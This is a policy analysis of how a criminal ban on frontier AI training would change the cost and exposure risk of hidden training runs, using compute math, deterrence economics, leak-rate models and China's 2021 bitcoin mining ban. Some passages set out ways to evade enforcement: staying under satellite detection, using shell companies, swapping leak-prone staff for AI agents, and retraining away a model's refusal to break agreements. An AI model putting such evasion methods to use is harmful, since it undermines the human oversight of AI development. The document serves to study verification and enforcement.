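# How much criminalization would raise the cost and visibility of clandestine frontier AI training

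## What a ban would forbid and how large a hidden training run would be

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, carry out these runs in data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some legislators and researchers fear that the resulting systems could escape human control, and they want governments to forbid the largest runs. One bill in the US Congress would send violators to prison. A criminal ban might end the runs, or it might push them abroad or into secrecy. The cost of hiding a run, and the time before someone discovers it, depend first on its physical size, because a project that fits in a rented office is easier to hide than one that draws as much electricity as a city.

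### What a training run needs

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips run the model on text, measure how badly it predicts each next word fragment, or token, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

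Training consists of arithmetic, so researchers measure the size of a run by the total number of operations it uses. One arithmetic operation is one FLOP. (FLOP per second measures speed instead.) For the first stage of training, total FLOP is close to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

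AI chips differ in speed, so analysts usually measure hardware in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. The chips in a large run must exchange their corrections to the parameters every few seconds, so developers pack them close together and connect them with links far faster than ordinary internet lines. An H100 draws about 700 watts by itself. Servers, networking and cooling bring the total to between 1 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a big cluster needs its own cooling plant and either a high-capacity grid connection or generators.

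Skilled staff are scarcer than buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. It also puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 a chip.

### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

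The number of chips a run needs follows from one formula:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could compute without delays for data, and utilization is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 chips. The 40% figure is realistic, if slightly generous. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which implies about 35% utilization.

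The table extends the calculation to larger runs. The shares in its last column are based on a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes from the research group Epoch AI. The shares are rough because those chips differ in speed.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Price of the chips | Share of the world's frontier chips |
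|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW | $9 million | 1 in 70,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3–4 MW | $90 million | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 30–40 MW | $900 million | 1 in 700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 300–400 MW | $9 billion | 1 in 70 |

These figures cover only one successful run. The real requirement is higher because a developer also needs chips for trial runs. The later stages of training also raise it, since they usually achieve lower utilization while the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts.

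A violator could use fewer chips by training in 8-bit arithmetic or by training for longer. Using 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, at some risk to the stability of the run, but training for longer saves more chips. Spread over a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900 chips instead of 29,000, and 8-bit arithmetic could cut that to about 4,000, drawing 4 to 6 megawatts. However, the model would arrive most of a year later, and others would have more months to notice the run.

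The size of today's largest runs is partly guesswork, because developers seldom publish the numbers. Scher and colleagues could give confident estimates for only some recent models. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formula above, that is about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. The largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and if that pace continued, the biggest runs of late 2026 used a few times 10^27 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days and draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. This projection could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

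### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent proposal for criminal penalties is a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They introduced it on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two use different criteria.

The permanent ban defines forbidden systems by what they can do. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a less capable system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize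 today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes the bill, counts six of these traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

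Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which predates the introduced text, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty," meaning dissolution, for companies. It compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to *Reason*, criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

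The capability test implies no particular number of chips, which makes the size of a hidden violation hard to estimate. A developer may not know whether a model will show a listed trait until training is well under way or over, and a well-designed small run could qualify even if a poorly designed large one did not. Reason also argues that today's leading models already meet the definition, since the sponsors have said that current systems can automate research to build smarter AI. If a court agreed, the ban on possession would cover models that already exist. Hiding one of those takes a few storage drives and no data center, although running it for many users still takes many chips. The pause sets a compute threshold of 10^25, which is much easier to convert into hardware. A run of that size needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and 3 to 4 megawatts.

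The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, is very unlikely to pass in its present form. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Donald Trump opposed international control of AI in a speech at the United Nations that same week. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a follow-up "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI), which he thought some Republicans might support. Its drafters would probably have to decide whether to define the offense by capability, by FLOP or by both.

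### Where other proposals draw the line

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

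Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic, so someone who stayed within the hardware limit could break the main prohibition only very slowly unless they found a way to join several small clusters. The approval rule for mid-sized runs would be much easier to evade, because the same 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

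At the other end, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Laws already in force use thresholds between these extremes to impose safety and reporting duties, but they leave the training itself legal. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 frontier AI law applies above 10^26 FLOP.

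Some bills would penalize other conduct or have little prospect of becoming law. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation program. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prevent superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

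### Why the threshold matters so much

A compute threshold, the level above which a law forbids or regulates training, sets the size of the smallest violation an enforcer has to find. Raising the threshold from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP makes that violation a thousand times larger, from a few server racks to one of the largest industrial sites in a region. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters of about 10 megawatts or more, which is equivalent to 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The smallest violation of the MIRI draft or the Sanders-Casar pause would fall below that detectable size. Violating a 10^27 cap in 100 days would take a cluster about thirty times larger than the detectable minimum.

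A lower threshold would forbid more of the dangerous work but leave police searching for smaller runs. Aguirre's cap would permit runs twice the size of Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, and they propose restricting AI research for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten study how well enforcement holds up as the computation needed for a dangerous system shrinks. They call the threshold at which a given policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point." In their analysis, searching for hidden chips stops working before tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites does.

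Depending on its aims, a hidden project may need far more compute than the legal threshold. Secretly repeating 2023-level training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would violate both the MIRI draft and the American pause, but the resulting model would be well behind those already in public use unless better algorithms made up the difference. Matching the strongest models of 2026 with current methods would probably take 10^27 FLOP or more. Anyone estimating cost or detection therefore has to specify which project they mean.

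### Stopped, displaced or hidden

A run counts as stopped if its operator abandons it or shrinks it below the threshold. Shrinking may be common. A company could comply with a 10^25 limit by training at 9 × 10^24 and put its effort into better algorithms.

Displacement means moving the activity to a place where it is legal or tolerated. A displaced run does not need to hide from the local authorities and may operate openly. A ban faces a similar problem even if no company moves, because rivals already working elsewhere can continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under a US-China agreement without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

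A clandestine run is one that exceeds the legal threshold and that its operator hides from the authority enforcing the ban. A company might combine relocation with concealment by moving its chips to a permissive country and hiding who owns them, to protect executives who live in its home country.

How hard a training run is to hide depends at least as much on who is hiding it, and from whom, as on its size. A company hiding from its own government has to obtain chips, electricity and staff in a country whose police can search its premises and arrest its managers. A company sheltered by its government has to hide from other countries instead, and local officials might ignore the site, supply it with power or lie about it to foreign inspectors. In a state program, the government pays for and directs the run, and can put it on a military base, behind secrecy laws, with staff who face prison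 for talking.

A 20-year sentence directly threatens the first of these operators. It means little to the other two while they stay at home, because the government that would have to prosecute them is protecting or running the project. Pressure on them has to come from abroad. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and would let countries escalate to disrupting the project if those failed.

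## How criminal penalties change a project's costs and its risk of exposure

A 20-year sentence deters a company's managers only if they think someone might catch them and if the punishment outweighs what they hope to gain. Economists usually analyze this choice as Becker (1974) did in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offense when its expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) exceeds the utility of spending the same time and money on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offense as

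p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain from the offense, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the person places on a given sum. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average sum, so the condition for offending becomes much simpler:

benefit > cost + p × f

This version assumes that a convicted offender keeps the benefit. A company caught training a forbidden model would probably lose the model too, which changes the condition to (1 − p) × benefit > cost + p × f.

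### A firm and an executive

Suppose a company could secretly train a model at 10^26 FLOP for $1.2 billion, including $900 million for chips, and expects to earn $3 billion from it if it isn't convicted. With a fine of $1 billion, the run would be profitable on average unless the chance of conviction exceeded 45%. If the penalty were dissolution and the company were worth $50 billion, a 3.4% chance of conviction would be enough to make the run unprofitable on average. A shell company created for this one run has nothing else to lose, so dissolution would deter its owners only if the chance of conviction exceeded 60%. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill would therefore deter an established developer much more than a shell company.

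Prison sentences punish the people behind a shell company. Becker measures the cost of a sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom, so the same sentence costs a high earner more. For an executive who earns $5 million a year and would pay another $5 million a year to stay free, a 20-year sentence costs about $125 million, with future years discounted at 5%. At a 10% chance of conviction, the expected cost is $12.5 million, and a risk-neutral executive would want at least that much extra pay to take part.

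Most people dislike large risks and would ask for more. If the executive's wealth, future earnings and freedom are worth $200 million in total, and each doubling of that total matters equally to the executive, the required bonus rises to about $18 million. The company in the example could easily afford that. However, many executives would refuse at any price. Becker's model allows for this by including willingness to break the law among the factors that determine how often a person offends.

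### Certainty and severity

In the risk-neutral formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size. Since police and courts are expensive, this seems to imply that it is best to catch very few offenders and punish them very harshly. Becker observed that many countries had done roughly this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also showed that making punishment more severe deters people who dislike risk more than making it more likely by the same proportion, and that the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk.

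The evidence favors certainty. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin restates the conclusion of his influential 2013 review: the likelihood of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing:

- In a randomized trial, a credible threat of even a short jail term strongly increased the payment of overdue court fines.
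- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions faced at least 25 years for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Two studies looked for a drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts could sentence them. Neither found convincing evidence of one.

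Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional crimes and perhaps none. Part of his explanation is that people can lose their jobs, friends and reputation from an arrest alone.

These studies concern people who owed fines, people with felony records and teenagers, who differ in many ways from AI company managers. A manager would probably consult lawyers and plan for years, which might make the length of a sentence matter more. A well-paid engineer would also lose more from an arrest than most defendants do, which strengthens the case that the certainty of punishment matters. On balance, most of the deterrence probably comes from a credible chance of any prison term. In the executive's case, doubling a sentence from 10 to 20 years raises its discounted cost by only about 60%. The longer term may be more useful to prosecutors, who can offer a large reduction to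 a participant who testifies against the others.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects criminalization under an international agreement to cut the effort going into frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. Even a 99% reduction could leave room for a large training run. One percent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 200,000, and a single project that controlled them all could train a model using well over 10^26 FLOP.

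### How legal risk becomes a price

People in an illegal business usually demand a risk premium, which is extra pay for risking punishment. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman developed this idea for drug markets in their 1986 paper "Risks and Prices." Construction workers earn more for dangerous work underground than for similar work on the surface, and by the same logic drug dealers earn more because they risk prison and violence. Dealers pass this cost on to their customers.

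Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, revisited the theory and broke down the retail cost of cocaine in the United States in 1990:

| Component | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |
| Compensation for risk of prison | 24% |
| Retail labor | 13% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Higher-level labor | about 3% |
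| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

Almost all of the price increase from importing cocaine is also payment for risk. A delivery company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price.

According to Caulkins and Reuter, a cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. The theory predicts that tougher enforcement should raise prices, and they still think it does on average over the long run, but that other forces can outweigh this effect for years. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (2003) explores whether dealers respond to risk differently from how the simplest economic models predict.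 Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, conclude that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels, but they find little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest or seizure raises them further. This fits Nagin's finding about long sentences. A ban with modest enforcement seems to achieve most of the price increase that a ban can.

The drug figures transfer poorly to AI training, because cocaine costs almost nothing to make and a training run costs a great deal. Suppose a hidden project employs 200 engineers who each earn $1 million a year and value their freedom at another $1 million a year. A five-year sentence would cost each engineer about $8.7 million. At a 10% chance of conviction, they would want about $870,000 each to accept the risk, or roughly $170 million in total. A 10% chance of losing $900 million in chips would add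 $90 million. Legal risk would then raise the project's costs by something like a fifth, whereas it multiplies the cost of smuggled cocaine many times over.

The theory also assumes a competitive market with many sellers. The market for a secret frontier run would have only a few buyers and perhaps a few dozen serious suppliers, so prices would depend on bargaining. A broker who knows that a project cannot buy 29,000 chips anywhere else can charge almost anything the project can pay, and an engineer with a rare skill is in a similar position. But a ban would also destroy many legal jobs in frontier AI, and engineers who had lost well-paid work might accept a smaller risk premium. The project would have to pay any such premium up front, whereas a drug dealer passes it on to customers.

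Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one, although they note that prevention is hard to test. A ban on frontier training would begin with almost no illegal market, so some inputs may not be for sale at any price. Drug dealers also avoid owning machinery because police could find it, and they dilute and package their product by hand instead, but a training run requires machinery.

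### When lawful partners withdraw

Criminal law threatens a company and everyone who knowingly helps it, whereas a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense and a licensing rule as a delay. In the United States, a person who deliberately assists a federal crime can receive the same punishment as the person who commits it. The Sanders-Casar bill would also make funding a forbidden system a separate offense.

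Most suppliers earn too little from one customer to accept that risk. A bank that lends at 8% loses money on average if there is a 10% yearly chance that police will seize the collateral and leave the loan unpaid. Insurers would have little reason to cover the site, because courts generally refuse to enforce insurance for deliberate crimes. A chip manufacturer or a large landlord would risk its whole lawful business for one sale or lease. The project would have to rely on its owners' money and on suppliers who do not know what they are supporting or who specialize in breaking the law.

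Losing access to bank loans could cost a project about as much as losing some of its chips. A company that had planned to borrow 60% of the price of a $900 million cluster at 8% would pay about $92 million more each year if it had to raise that money from investors who demanded a 25% return.

The project would also lose the protection of the courts, which generally refuse to enforce an agreement to commit a crime. A broker could keep a deposit and deliver nothing, or an engineer could leave with a copy of the model. Drug dealers face the same problem, which helps explain why compensation for physical risk is the largest item in the cocaine table. An AI company is less likely to resort to violence, but it would have to pay in small installments, test every shipment and rely heavily on people it already trusts, all of which would slow the work.

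Criminalization would give investigators powers that regulators often lack. With probable cause to suspect a crime, US police can obtain a warrant to search homes, offices and computers. Scher points out that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a search may well find records of the work. He also suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as members of a secret project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent out their hardware. Even a few well-publicized stings would make it dangerous to answer a genuine offer.

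Banks can help find suspects as well. In the United States, they have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe a case from the early 2010s in which one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They propose similar monitoring for large purchases of AI hardware, but expect violators to respond by using shell companies.

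Extradition is less reliable than warrants. Most extradition treaties apply only when the conduct is a serious crime in both countries, so if only the United States banned the training, it could not extradite an engineer who had moved to a country where it was legal. The United States and China have no extradition treaty. A state program, or a company sheltered by its government, would lose its foreign lenders and suppliers but could keep its domestic ones.

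### What a ban hides and what it reveals

AI companies publicize much of what an investigator would want to know. They announce new data centers to impress investors and customers, advertise jobs and publish research. A company that continued in secret would stop all of this, and outside observers would lose some of their easiest sources. Scher expects a few violators to still leave public clues, for instance by publishing findings for ideological reasons.

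The same ban could make large undeclared buildings more suspicious. Imagine a region with 200 sites that look from outside like they could hold a big AI cluster, one of which hides an illegal run. An inspector who picks a site at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. If the law requires operators to declare such sites and 190 lawful operators do so, the inspector can pick from the 10 undeclared sites instead, and the chance rises to 10%. Failing to declare a site would also be an offense in itself, so prosecutors would not have to prove what its chips had computed.

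This benefit comes mostly from the duty to declare. Under a criminal ban without a register, companies would say nothing and the inspector would still have 200 candidates. Inspectors could also check a register against other records. For example, Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's AI chip imports with the needs of its declared facilities, since a large surplus would point to a hidden site.

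Research is much harder to detect from its buildings than training is. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, although promising ideas often fail at larger scale, so testing them requires bigger experiments. To find small-scale work, investigators depend mainly on people who know about it.

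### The chance that an insider talks

Suppose that N people know enough to expose a project, and that each has the same small chance q of revealing it in any given year, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so within t years is

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t)

The term 1 − q is the chance that one person keeps the secret for one year. A project with 500 insiders needs 1,500 person-years of silence to stay hidden for three years. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure over those three years is about 78%.

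The answer depends heavily on q. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three secrets that insiders had exposed. They were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For each case he took the largest plausible number of people involved and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out. His estimates were about 4 leaks per million person-years for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 per million, or 0.0245% a year, for the FBI case. The table applies the formula to those rates and to 0.1%.

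| People and duration | q = 0.0004% | q = 0.0245% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 3 years | 0.6% | 31% | 78% |
| 500 people, 1 year | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 100 people, 3 years | 0.1% | 7% | 26% |
| 50 people, 1 year | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |

Grimes's own equation differs slightly because its expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year. It gives 69% instead of 78% for the largest project at the highest rate, and nearly identical results when leaks are rare.

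Grimes's lowest leak rate is almost certainly too low for a clandestine training run. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as insiders to PRISM, although he acknowledged that far fewer probably knew about it. He chose the high count to show that large conspiracies fail even under assumptions that favor the conspirators. If only 1,000 people had known, the same calculation would have given a rate of about 0.012% per person per year, 30 times his figure.

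Other problems push the estimate in the opposite direction. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, but including them would lower the average leak rate. Hagen also argues that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal PRISM. A reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), identified an error in Grimes's treatment of groups that shrink over time. The results for groups of constant size still stand, and Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a corrected formula. Even with corrections, three cases whose leak rates differ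 by a factor of up to 60 can't produce a reliable estimate.

For a company hiding from its own government, a leak rate between 0.03% and 0.3% per insider per year seems reasonable. The low end is close to the FBI figure, which probably understates the true rate in the FBI case because Grimes counted the entire forensic staff as insiders. The high end allows for employees who believe the technology could kill people, including them, and who can report it to police who want such reports. With 500 insiders over three years, this range implies a 36% to 99% chance of exposure. A state program can choose its staff for loyalty, tell each of them very little and imprison anyone who talks, so its leak rate could easily be ten times lower. Its chance of exposure would then be roughly 4% to 36% over the same period. Even so, informants helped to expose some secret nuclear programs.

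The formula also applies the same leak rate to every project, which makes exposure look more certain than it is. If half of all projects had a leak rate of 0.2% and the other half had staff who never leaked, the average rate would still be 0.1%, but only about 48% of the large three-year projects would be exposed, compared with 78% if they all leaked at the average rate. Nearly all the projects still hidden would be those whose staff never leaked, and waiting longer would not expose them.

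Hagen also argues that leaks do not always convince the public, and that a secret often needs to last only until the conspirators have what they want. Public doubt is a smaller obstacle for police, who need only enough evidence for a search. The short period of secrecy is a serious problem for them, because a training run that finishes in 100 days, after several months of preparation, might need to stay secret for only a year. Police could then arrive after someone had copied the finished model elsewhere.

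### Protecting and paying informants

Employees are more likely to talk when talking is safe and well rewarded. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if people who betray it suffer little harm and are well rewarded. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies the term to Snowden's disclosures. Governments can influence both the harm and the reward.

Existing and proposed AI whistleblower laws mainly reduce the personal risk of reporting. California's 2025 frontier AI law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would let workers across the country seek reinstatement and back pay if an employer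 punished them for reporting AI security flaws or violations. Making a training run a crime would widen protection in some places, such as California, where a broader law already covers employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities.

Job protection would mean little to an engineer in a hidden project, because the job would be a crime. The engineer would first want immunity from prosecution, and perhaps physical protection or money. The best-known model for paying informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial misconduct, which offers 10–30% of the penalties collected. According to Scher, the program has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In a 2016 case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards.

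A similar scheme for AI could fund rewards by selling seized chips, since a dissolved shell company may have no money left for fines. If the government sold a $900 million cluster at its purchase price, a share of 10–30% would be worth $90 million to $270 million, far more than the roughly $870,000 that each engineer in the earlier example wanted for accepting the risk of prison. A project could not afford to match the reward for each of its insiders, so it would have to rely on their loyalty, fear or ignorance. No comparable program exists for secret AI training, and it is unknown how much such a reward would raise the leak rate.

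Informing on a government is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state under inspection might block or alter employees' messages and punish the senders. One of its remedies is to have every relevant employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so nobody can tell who said something important. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Cash rewards are more awkward between governments because, as Scher and colleagues note, they may look like paying citizens to betray their countries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart still judge whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, partly because they can test many kinds of claims.

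### Replacing insiders with AI agents

Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organization small as a way to evade whistleblowers, and AI is making this easier. Software agents can write code, run experiments and monitor training, tasks that a project would otherwise give to people who could report it. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans remained important in AI research but that the balance would probably shift substantially toward AI within several years. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, using agents to cut the number of insiders from 500 to 50 lowers the chance of exposure over three years from 78% to 14%. The project would also have fewer people to compensate for the risk of prison.

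Even with AI agents doing some of the work, a large cluster still needs electricians, cooling technicians, guards and suppliers. Many of them could work without knowing what the chips were doing. But if the law required operators to declare large sites, a technician could recognize a violation just by noticing that the building was missing from the register.

AI agents might refuse to help. Scher and Thiergart propose building AI systems that will not violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of that time, but they expected it to be much harder for more capable ones. The safeguard would fail if a project had its own model without the restriction, or a downloaded model whose restriction it could remove by further training.

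## Where bitcoin miners went after China's 2021 ban

A company that faces punishment at home may find it easier to leave than to hide. Bitcoin mining is probably the best-documented case of a computing industry leaving a country for this reason. China had almost half of the world's mining capacity when it banned the business in mid-2021. World capacity fell by about half within weeks, then took about six months to recover as mining grew elsewhere.

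### Why miners follow cheap power

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess at the solution to a numerical puzzle. The owner of the first machine to find one adds the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and receives newly created bitcoins. Analysts measure mining capacity by hashrate, the number of guesses that machines make per second. They count it in exahashes per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

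Bitcoin's software adjusts mining difficulty roughly every two weeks so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) calls this a zero-sum game. Total rewards don't depend on total effort, so when some miners shut down, the others earn more. If a ban has no lasting effect on bitcoin's price, capacity should grow in other countries until world hashrate recovers.

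Miners everywhere receive the same reward for the same work, so the price of electricity largely decides where they operate. Before the ban, Chinese miners moved with the seasons to find cheaper electricity. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was plentiful, while coal-dependent Xinjiang's share fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Many companies therefore already knew how to move a mine when the government closed them all.

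### The orders of 2021

Inner Mongolia proposed in late February 2021 to close its bitcoin mines by the end of April. The national campaign began on May 18, when three financial industry bodies barred banks and payment companies from serving cryptocurrency customers. On May 21, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to "crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading behavior." According to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s Latest Crackdown on Cryptocurrencies* (2021), no Chinese body of such high rank had threatened a crackdown before.

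Four provinces and regions hosted nearly 90% of Chinese mining, and all acted within a month. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) dates Inner Mongolia's measures to May 25, Xinjiang's order to June 9, Yunnan's to June 12 and Sichuan's to June 18. Companies in Xinjiang had until 2 p.m. on June 9 to comply, Forkast reported. Sichuan gave power companies until June 25 to inspect and disconnect mines, but Chinese media reported that every mine in the province lost power at midnight on June 20, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

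The government's main planning agency did not publish detailed national rules until September 24, about three months after most known mines had been shut. Its notice prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

None of these orders made mining itself a crime. Officials enforced them mainly by cutting off electricity and sometimes by seizing machines. The episode is therefore good evidence of what happens when one country closes an industry that others leave open, but it provides little evidence about the effect of prison sentences.

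### The fall and recovery of world mining

Analysts estimate world hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear. Luck affects the daily figures, so published lows differ. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin Hashrate Rebounds After China's Mining Operations Were Shut Down* cites a 53% fall, from a peak of 181 exahashes per second on May 13 to 85 on July 2. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 on June 27. In *Geographic shift* (2021), Rauchs puts the drop in June at 38%, close to China's share of world mining before the crackdown.

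Hashrate had recovered about half of its loss by September 9. The Cambridge Centre considered the recovery almost complete by December 21, when the network reached 194 exahashes per second, and hashrate set a record of 248 in February 2022. If hashrate fell steadily from mid-May to early July and then rose steadily until December 21, the world lost about two months of mining at the May rate. The ban reduced mining worldwide for about half a year.

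Because mining rewards are zero-sum, the shutdown of Chinese machines left a larger share for miners elsewhere. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Bitcoin Mining Hash Rate Is Seeing An Unprecedented Restructuring* reports that blocks took an average of 12.6 minutes in June and miners earned 23% fewer bitcoins than in May. The mining puzzle became easier on July 3. By August, a given amount of hashrate earned more than twice as many dollars as at its June low, which gave miners outside China a strong reason to switch on every machine they could.

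The table shows how the Cambridge Centre's estimates of each country's share changed.

| Share of world hashrate | Sept. 2019 | April 2021 | June 2021 | Aug. 2021 | Jan. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 34.3% | 0% | 21.1% |
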